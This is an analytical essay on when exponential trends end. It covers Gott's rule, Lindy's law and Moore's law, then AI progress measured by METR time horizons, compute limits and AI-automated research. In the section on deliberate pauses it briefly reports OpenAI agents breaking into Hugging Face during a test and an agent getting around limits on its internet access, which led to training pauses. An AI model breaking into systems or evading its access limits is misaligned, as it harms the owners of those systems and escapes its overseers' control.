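In an online debate in 2025, some people argued that a model of growth should include an ending even if nobody can date it. They said that an exponential forecast leaves out half the model and encourages foolish investments. In their view, forecasters are still to blame if they leave out the end of the trend, just as an investor who never considers a crash still loses money in one. They wanted forecasters to give a range for the ceiling, or at least to say when they expected the model to stop working.

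Their opponents replied that a model only has to work for the period in question. Someone calculating where a baseball will land can treat gravity as constant, although it weakens with height. A forecaster can likewise stop the chart at a sensible date. Adding a ceiling makes the forecast look more complete but can make it much worse if the ceiling comes from fitting noise.

Wrongly assuming that a trend is at its midpoint can cause a much larger error than ignoring its ceiling. Suppose a measure that has been doubling every two years is at 1% of its ceiling. If it follows a logistic curve, it will reach 24 times its present level in ten years. An exponential forecast gives 32 times, about 30% too high. A forecaster who assumes the measure is already at the midpoint of its S-curve expects it to slightly less than double, which is too low by a factor of almost 13.

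If the measure is at its midpoint, extending the old exponential rate makes the forecast more than 16 times too high. But this mistake is easier to avoid, because growth at the midpoint has already dropped to half its old rate. So for most early trends, the opponents seem right that guessing a ceiling does more harm than leaving it out.

The critics are still right that the forecast should mention that the trend might end. A forecaster can do this without guessing a ceiling, by extending the exponential for a stated period and giving a probability that it will end sooner. If little is known about the trend's causes, the forecaster could base that probability on its age.

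### Gott's argument

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott was contemplating the Berlin Wall when he thought of a way to estimate how much longer something will last from its current age (recounted in Caves 2000, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*). The Wall was then eight years old, and Gott assumed that he was not seeing it at a special time. This gave a 50% chance that he was in the middle half of its life, in which case it would last for another one third to three times its current age, or 2⅔ to 24 more years. The Wall came down 20 years later.

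The general version assumes that the fraction f of a thing's life already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. At age t, the remaining life is t × (1 − f)/f. There is a 95% chance that f lies between 1/40 and 39/40, so the 95% interval for the remaining life runs from t/39 to 39t. The chance of lasting at least another s years is t/(t + s). Gott published the argument in *Nature* in 1993, when the journal was 123 years old, and gave it a 95% chance of lasting between 3.15 and 4,800 more years.

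Caves (2008), in a second paper called *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that this reasoning works only for something whose age is unknown. If people look at many things at random times, half of those things will be in the first half of their lives. But someone who learns the age of a particular thing should also consider how long things of its kind last. Let P(T) be the probability, judged in advance, that such a thing lasts at least T years. At age t, the chance of another s years is then

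P(t + s) / P(t).

This matches Gott's formula at every age only if P(T) is proportional to 1/T, which means that the thing has no typical lifespan.

Caves challenged Gott's rule with a bet. He collected the ages of 24 dogs in his university department and picked the six that were over ten years old. Gott's rule gave each an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet $1,000 per dog that it would not live that long, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, saying that his rule applied to a dog chosen at random from the whole sample. Caves would have won all six bets.

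The rule can also make an early end seem too likely. For a healthy one-month-old baby, it implies a 2.5% chance of dying within a day, which is far too high given what we know about human lifespans.

Gott's assumption that we ask about a trend at a random point in its life is also doubtful for technological trends. People tend to ask after a trend has become famous, or when engineers have just reported a serious obstacle.

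### Lindy's law and a seven-year-old trend

A related rule, Lindy's law, takes its name from a New York delicatessen where comedians discussed how long shows would run. According to this law, a thing's expected remaining life is proportional to its age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) derives the distribution of lifetimes that this requires. The expected remaining life at age t is the area under P beyond t, divided by P(t). If it equals a·t for some constant a, the area beyond t is a·t·P(t). Differentiating both sides gives

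−P(t) = a·P(t) + a·t·P′(t), so P′(t)/P(t) = −c/t, where c = 1 + 1/a.

P(t) is therefore proportional to t^(−c), which is a Pareto distribution with exponent c. The chance of ending in the coming year is roughly c/t, so it falls as the thing gets older. The chance of lasting another s years is (t/(t + s))^c, which is Gott's formula when c = 1. Cook (2012) explains in *Beethoven, The Beatles, and Beyoncé* that a Pareto distribution keeps the same exponent after the thing has survived for a while. The mean remaining life is t/(c − 1) if c is greater than 1, and infinite if c is 1.

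Alexander proposes Lindy's law as the default for trends that nobody understands. He imagines a visitor who knows nothing about geysers reading a sign that gives the time of one's last eruption. If it erupted ten minutes ago, another eruption within the next hour seems likely, and Gott's formula puts the chance at 86%. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the formula puts the chance at about one in a billion.

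He then treats rapid progress in AI as a seven-year-old trend and calculates a 22% chance that it will end within two years. This is 1 − 7/9, so he is using an exponent of 1. But he also writes that such a trend should continue "on average" for another seven years. With an exponent of 1, seven years is the median remaining life, and the mean is infinite. A mean of seven years requires an exponent of 2, which raises the chance that the trend will end within two years to 40%.

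| Exponent | Ends within 2 years | Lasts 20 more years | Median remaining life | Mean remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 26% | 7 years | Infinite |
| 1.5 | 31% | 13% | 4.1 years | 14 years |
| 2 | 40% | 7% | 2.9 years | 7 years |

So the estimated risk of an early end can nearly double depending on whether "about as long again" refers to the median or the mean. Alexander also describes the estimate as the time until the trend changes shape. A trend can change shape by speeding up, so the chance of a slowdown is lower than these figures.

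He argues that people who expect AI progress to stop short of some level should either explain what causes that progress or accept Lindy's law as the default. That is reasonable, but the default doesn't justify much optimism either, since even with an exponent of 1, a seven-year-old trend has only about a one in four chance of lasting another twenty years.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) explains why a trend's age can help predict when it will end, even if trends don't become sturdier as they get older. Suppose half of all trends have a 20% chance of ending each year and the other half have a 2% chance, and nobody can tell them apart. A new trend then has an 11% chance of ending in its first year. After twenty years, most of the fragile trends have ended and 98% of the survivors are of the sturdier kind, so the average risk has fallen to 2.3% a year, even though no individual trend's risk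 has changed.

In this example the risk never falls below 2%, so the expected remaining life stops growing once a trend is a few decades old. For Lindy's law to hold at every age, some trends would need risks arbitrarily close to zero. The forum page *the lindy effect* quotes Ord's conclusion that the rule can give a good estimate when information is scarce, but may become less accurate than other methods as more information comes in.

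### Applying the rule to Moore's law

Moore's law was 61 years old in 2026, so Gott's rule gives it an even chance of lasting at least another 61 years. If transistor counts doubled every two years for that long, a chip would have about 1.5 billion (2^30.5) times as many transistors as today. Nvidia's B200 has 208 billion, so a chip with 1.5 billion times as many would have about 3 × 10²⁰, which would cover 2.4 square kilometres at the B200's density.

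Engineers might stack the transistors instead. If each transistor fitted into a cube 10 nm wide, the whole chip would take up about a third of a litre. But if one transistor in ten erased a bit a billion times a second, the chip would, by Landauer's formula, release at least 90 megawatts of heat at room temperature. A B200 uses about one kilowatt. The transistors would have to run far more slowly or avoid erasing bits.

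The top of Gott's 95% interval, at which Moore's law continues for 2,379 years, is even less plausible. About 470 years of doubling would multiply the number of transistors by more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. With an exponent of 2, the median is 25 more years and a gain of about 6,000-fold, which is easier to believe but still optimistic, because transistor density has recently grown more slowly.

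The rule also requires a starting date, and the age of the trend depends partly on what one chooses to measure. Moore published his forecast in 1965 but changed the rate in 1975, and Nordhaus dates the rapid growth of computing power to about 1940. If one counts transistors per piece of silicon on Nvidia's largest chips, the two-year doubling has arguably already ended.

Clock speed is another test of Gott's rule. In 2000 it had been growing exponentially for 29 years, counting from Intel's first microprocessor, so by Gott's rule the growth had a 15% chance of ending within five years. It levelled off at about that time. An outcome with a 15% probability is not very surprising, and one case cannot refute the rule. But Agarwal and colleagues had better grounds for their forecast in 2000, because they had studied the causes of the slowdown.

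### When a known limit should override age

Caves recommends Gott's rule only if nobody can identify a relevant time scale. If an exponential trend has a known limit, its time scale is the number of doublings left multiplied by the doubling time. Ho and colleagues estimate that the energy efficiency of conventional chips could keep improving at the recent pace for 14 to 27 years from 2023. Computing has been getting more efficient since the 1940s, so Gott's rule, which uses only a trend's age, would give a median of about 80 more years. For conventional chips, the estimate based on physical limits should take priority.

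The estimate is less informative about computing in general, because a limit should outweigh a trend's age only to the extent that it applies to every route by which the trend could continue. Timp's limit for silicon dioxide, for example, applied to only one route.

Ceilings are often easiest to estimate when the measure is a share of something. Suppose 5% of households own a new product, that share doubles every two years, and between half and all households will eventually buy one. On a logistic curve, the inflection point is 6.3 years away if the ceiling is 50% and 8.5 years away if it is 100%, so doubling the ceiling delays the inflection point by only about two years. The date still depends on the shape of the curve, which is why *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* recommends drawing the exponential first and then estimating how far the real trend will lag behind it.

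A physical limit gives the latest possible date for the end of a trend, but the trend can end much earlier, as the growth in aircraft speeds did when customers would not pay for more. A trend's age roughly reflects such risks, since a trend that has lasted for decades has had enough demand to continue that long. A forecaster who knows of a distant physical limit but little about demand could therefore estimate the end date from the trend's age and rule out any date after the trend would reach the limit.

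### Whether trends have Pareto lifetimes

Nobody appears to have shown that the lifetimes of technological trends follow a Pareto distribution. Ord notes that experiments have confirmed the Lindy effect for some categories but not others, so evidence about books or Broadway shows may not apply to trends.

In principle, a simple test would be to plot the number of trends that survive to each age, a method that *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) describes for species. If lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution, the points form a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If the risk of ending is the same every year, they form a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic.

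Researchers would first have to agree on when each trend began and ended. They would also need to include short trends, which rarely get into databases of technology, and allow for trends that are still continuing. Even a good sample might not show which model of trend duration is right. Suppose 50 completed trends all lasted at least ten years. A Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2 predicts that about 12 of them would last at least twenty years. A constant yearly risk of ending, with the same median duration, predicts about nine, and that difference is too small to tell the two models apart.

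The difference is clearer at forty years, where the Pareto distribution predicts about three survivors and the constant risk gives only about a 28% chance of finding any. The result would therefore depend on a few very long trends, which are the ones researchers are most likely to have recorded.

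## The argument applied to progress in AI

Progress in AI is a current test of the argument from many routes. Developers have several ways to improve their systems, the best-known measures have grown exponentially, and later results have contradicted one published S-curve. A forecast can be about the inputs to AI (chips, electricity and money), scores on tests, or the useful work that the scores are meant to reflect. Inputs and scores have kept growing, while the evidence about useful work is mixed.

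### METR's time horizon

The most quoted measure comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. An AI model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it would complete half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. In early 2026 METR used 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a computer can check. For each model it fits the curve

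ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are constants for that model. The chance is 50% when log₂(t) = α/β. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β), because ln(0.8/0.2) is 1.39. If β is 0.6, it is a fifth of the 50% horizon.

METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. A 50% horizon also does not mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

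| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week (new tasks) |

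The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from a January update in which METR (2026) also estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. On METR's previous set of tasks, the last two figures were 165 and 109 days, so changing the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time by about a fifth. Progress sped up on both sets, so a single exponential describes the whole period poorly.

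METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. Even Claude Opus 4.5's horizon had a confidence interval of 2.8 to 12 hours. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and that the results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices. A 20% error matters little for the trend, because it equals less than six weeks of progress at a four-month doubling time.

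*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives METR's next measurements, which include much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

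### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored about 126, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, almost twice as fast as before. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the index, unlike METR's measure, does not convert ability into the time humans take to do a task, so it can cover more tests but is harder to interpret.

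A straight line on the index corresponds to an exponential in the time horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Fifteen points a year would then mean a doubling every four months, close to METR's rate. Naam also reproduces an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours. Todd used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate a time horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models, which is close to METR's figure of a work week.

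This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both measures rely heavily on tests that a computer can mark, and developers train their models on similar problems. Both could therefore exaggerate progress in the same way. The index also cannot show whether progress is exponential, because the spacing of its points depends on its statistical model. A rise from 130 to 140 is not necessarily the same improvement as a rise from 150 to 160.

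### The S-curve of February 2026

In February 2026 Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months earlier. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The horizons must have been measured in minutes, since an error of five hours would exceed every horizon in the data. The typical error was therefore about 5 minutes for the logistic curve and 18 minutes for the exponential.

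Measuring errors in minutes gives the newest models most of the weight. Suppose a curve predicts 10 minutes for a model whose horizon is 5, and 156 minutes for one whose horizon is 173. The squared errors in minutes are 25 and 289, so the second counts almost twelve times as much as the first. If the errors are measured in natural logarithms, their squares are 0.48 and 0.011, so the first counts about 45 times as much as the second. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms, so it was not minimizing the error that Ge and colleagues used to compare the curves. They acknowledge that the comparison "is not fair", and that they tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it.

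Another of their results shows how much the fitting method matters. They tried a model in which basic ability and reasoning ability both grow exponentially and are multiplied together. The model reduces to a single exponential if reasoning adds almost nothing, so it could have matched METR's error of 340. Its error was 2,875 because they fitted it to successes and failures on individual tasks instead of to the horizons.

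Ge and colleagues preferred a version in which both abilities follow S-curves, the case their theorem about products of S-curves describes. In this version, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would do so in June 2026. Growth would then level off without another breakthrough as large as reasoning. This version's forecasts for the period up to July 2026 were similar to those of METR's exponential.

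The simple S-curve failed much sooner. In the data Ge and colleagues used, the best models of mid-2025 had horizons of about 100 minutes, so an inflection point in June 2025 implied a ceiling of roughly twice that, about three and a half hours. METR had already published an estimate of 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, though its confidence interval included the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 followed, at about 12 hours, in the month Ge and colleagues released their preprint.

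In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander gives a paper by Ge and colleagues first place in the "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", and points out that the next model released landed far from the paper's curve. However, Ge and colleagues wrote that their goal was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. But they also concluded that growth was "plateauing or possibly linear", and later results have matched that conclusion poorly.

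The exponential forecast they criticized was fragile, but it turned out to be too low. METR's original seven-month doubling time, applied to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes in November 2025, gives about eight hours for September 2026. GPT-6 Astra's work week is about five times as long, although METR measured it on different tasks. The data could not establish the growth rate for even the next year, let alone the ceiling.

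### What the October reanalysis changes

In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons from METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced log₂(t) with a flexible curve f, the same for every system:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t).

The curve can bend but never falls, so longer tasks cannot become easier on average. It turned out to be nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI system than one that takes 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore requires much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as equal tenfold steps.

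To test this, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their version was more accurate than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from GPT-4-era systems, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the two methods give almost the same results.

The reanalysis is consistent with the exponential growth. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted ability (α) and rescaled it, they almost exactly reproduced METR's original chart. This suggests that the chart is a good record of steadily rising ability but that its labels in minutes and hours are less exact than they look.

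The labels matter more for forecasts, because nobody knows the shape of f for tasks of weeks or months. The horizon could quadruple with hardly any gain in ability if f is flat between a week and a month, or stall while ability keeps rising as before if f is steep there. A bend in METR's chart would therefore not be enough to show that progress had changed.

In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the growth curve and raises another problem. Tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, and METR's method gives the horizon for a task of typical difficulty. Moss estimates that the method therefore overstates 80% horizons about tenfold. If the error stays constant, correcting it delays any milestone by only about a year, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings.

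### Whether the score tracks useful work

METR's tasks have clearer instructions than most jobs and need no knowledge of a particular company or project, so METR compares a two-hour task with what a new employee could do in two hours. It has also found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

The November update included some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of problems with checkable answers, but such training is much harder when nobody can quickly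 tell whether an answer is good.

AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended on the kind of work, with a rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

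Naam draws a more pessimistic conclusion from such data. He calculates that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for faulty tasks and tools, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times as long. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies.

OpenAI's percentages suggest how METR and Naam could both be right. If we treat the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks and assume that METR's formula applies, the 50% horizon rose from about 54 minutes in March to 2 hours 20 minutes in October, doubling every five months. But the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 17. In March, doubling a task's length halved the odds of success, while in October it reduced them by a little over a third. The agents improved most on long tasks that they still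 usually fail, and barely became more reliable on short ones.

This is a rough calculation from four estimates. The 80% figures lie far outside the measured range, although 17 minutes is close to Naam's 16. The mix of tasks that researchers give to agents may also have changed. Still, someone who needs reliable work could reasonably see little progress in a year when METR's headline number grew severalfold.

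### Six routes that share their inputs

Developers and forecasters mention at least six routes to better AI. All of them use computing power, or compute.

| Route | What it needs compute for |
|---|---|
| Larger training runs | Training bigger models on more data |
| Reasoning training | Generating and checking many attempts at each problem |
| More computation per answer | Longer reasoning, or several attempts, for each request |
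| Better algorithms | Experiments to find out which ideas work |
| Synthetic data | Running models to write and filter training material |
| AI doing AI research | Running the AI researchers and their experiments |

These are different engineering ideas, so one can succeed when another fails. If developers run out of human text, for example, synthetic data may help, and the shortage doesn't prevent longer reasoning. But a lack of chips, electricity or investment would affect all six. Suppose each route has a 40% chance of sustaining the trend by itself. If they were independent, the chance that all six fail would be about 5%. If there is also a 20% chance that compute stops growing and makes all six fail, the total chance of failure, by the earlier formula for shared causes, is about 24%.

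That example is too pessimistic in one respect. With a fixed supply of chips, training runs could not keep getting larger, but algorithms could keep improving for some time because better ones get more out of the same chips. A chip shortage would therefore slow the routes by different amounts, and progress would probably continue at a lower rate.

Some of the recent speed may also be temporary. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, argues that the growth of about tenfold a year will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reasoning training takes up a sizable share of compute. Suppose total compute grows fourfold a year, while the compute used for reasoning training starts at 1% of the total and grows twentyfold a year. Its share would be 5% after one year and 25% after two, and would exceed 100% in the third. Reasoning training would therefore run out of room to expand its share, and could then grow no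 faster than total compute. The November measurements, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, show no slowdown yet.

### How far training runs can grow

In August 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, the best-known study of these limits. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and they concluded that this growth could probably continue until 2030. A run might then use 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, about 10,000 times as many as were used to train GPT-4. Electricity was the tightest limit and would allow a run of about that size. Their central estimates of the largest run that each of the other limits would allow were 9 × 10²⁹ operations for the supply of chips, 2 × 10³⁰ for data, and 3 × 10³¹ for the delays that arise when large numbers of chips work together.

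Two years later, growth seems roughly on that path. Developers rarely publish the size of their training runs now, but an outside guess for Claude Mythos Preview is about 10²⁷ operations. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ would require another 200-fold increase, which would take 3.8 years at fourfold a year. Electricity still looks like a serious obstacle. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the 2030 run would need about 6 gigawatts, while the largest sites in 2026 reach only about one.

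The study came out a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, so it contains little about reasoning models, a route that produced much of the progress of the next two years. This supports Gwern's claim that forecasters overlook routes nobody has tried yet. But the new route depends on the same chips and electricity, so it did little to reduce the shared risk that the study examined.

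The spending required is the main reason to expect a slowdown after 2028. If compute grows fourfold a year and chips deliver 40% more compute per dollar each year, spending has to grow 2.9-fold a year. A company that spent $5 billion on its largest run in 2026 would have to spend about $41 billion in 2028 and $330 billion in 2030. If spending then stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper, doubling every two years instead of every six months.

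Customers have provided the money so far. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But such rates cannot last long. If revenue were $100 billion in 2026 and grew at even the 2024 rate, it would pass $10 trillion in 2030, or nearly a tenth of today's world output. Revenue growth would have to slow unless AI took over a large part of the economy's work by then.

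This argument gives a rough date for a slowdown in compute growth, but not in test scores. Scores could start improving more slowly before then if reasoning training runs out of easy gains, or later if better algorithms compensate for slower compute growth. Even so, forecasters know enough about costs and revenue to make better predictions than Lindy's law.

### When AI does the research

AI doing AI research is the route that could most plausibly continue without more chips. If better models are better at research, and that research produces still better models, progress might speed up even with a fixed amount of compute.

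The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the earlier rate. They attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the interval for their estimate as about 1.3 to 3 times.

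Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors. METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano can explain much of the acceleration by faster growth in spending and other inputs. If they are right, much of the progress that seems to come from a new route comes from putting more money into the old one.

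Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks when such a feedback loop would sustain itself with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers. In his model, AI has to improve in two ways. It must become able to do a larger share of research tasks, or the tasks left to people will limit progress. It must also do more research per unit of compute, or the fixed supply of chips will be spread too thinly over the tasks it has taken on. Neither improvement can replace the other, so the two don't count as separate routes to sustained progress.

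For each requirement, Tadepalli estimates a return, the number of doublings that one doubling of cumulative research effort produces. Both returns must be above 1, because otherwise each round of progress contributes less research effort than the next round requires. His central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). The loop sustained itself in 49% of his simulations. The result depended most on the speed of efficiency gains, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten.

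His model covers only the compute that runs the AI researchers, so it leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments or for training new models stalls progress. It also uses METR's time horizon to estimate how quickly AI takes over research tasks, so any gap between the horizon and real work would make the first return too high. The 49% therefore supports treating the question as open more than it supports even odds.

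Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling of speed at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims that a lack of compute makes extra research labour useless. He still thinks compute could plausibly become the bottleneck later. Some algorithms may also show their value only in larger models, in which case researchers could not find them without larger training runs. This route depends less on growing compute than the other five do, but nobody has shown that it can work without that growth.

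### Deliberate pauses

In 2026 developers themselves interrupted several routes at once. In July, during a test, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, the method used to train models to reason, for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic reported that it had paused training in its riskier environments for several weeks. In late September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it was pausing all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and that AI executives have jointly called for a slowdown.

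A pause of this kind can stop reasoning training, synthetic data production and research by AI agents at the same time, whatever their technical prospects. But short pauses hardly affect a trend. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, two weeks without progress leave a measure about 8% below its trend, while a year leaves it at a tenth of its trend. OpenAI's researchers also did a lot of work with AI despite the pauses there. The median researcher used 62% more agent time in October than in September, measured at list prices.

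One company's pause may not slow the field if its competitors continue, but a long pause by every leading developer would. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz accepts that his short forecasts would lengthen if companies or governments agreed on one. People could reverse a pause, unlike a physical limit. Chip factories and power plants would keep expanding in the meantime, so developers might resume with much more compute than before.

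Pauses in releases can also make the public record understate what companies can do. METR's chart plots public models by release date. If a developer finishes a stronger model and keeps it internal, the chart can flatten while capability continues to grow.

Most shared causes of failure, such as a war or an electricity shortage, have little to do with how well the routes are working. But a safety pause becomes more likely as the routes succeed, because more capable agents can do more damage. A forecaster who raises their estimate of technical progress should therefore also raise their estimate of the chance that someone will deliberately stop it.
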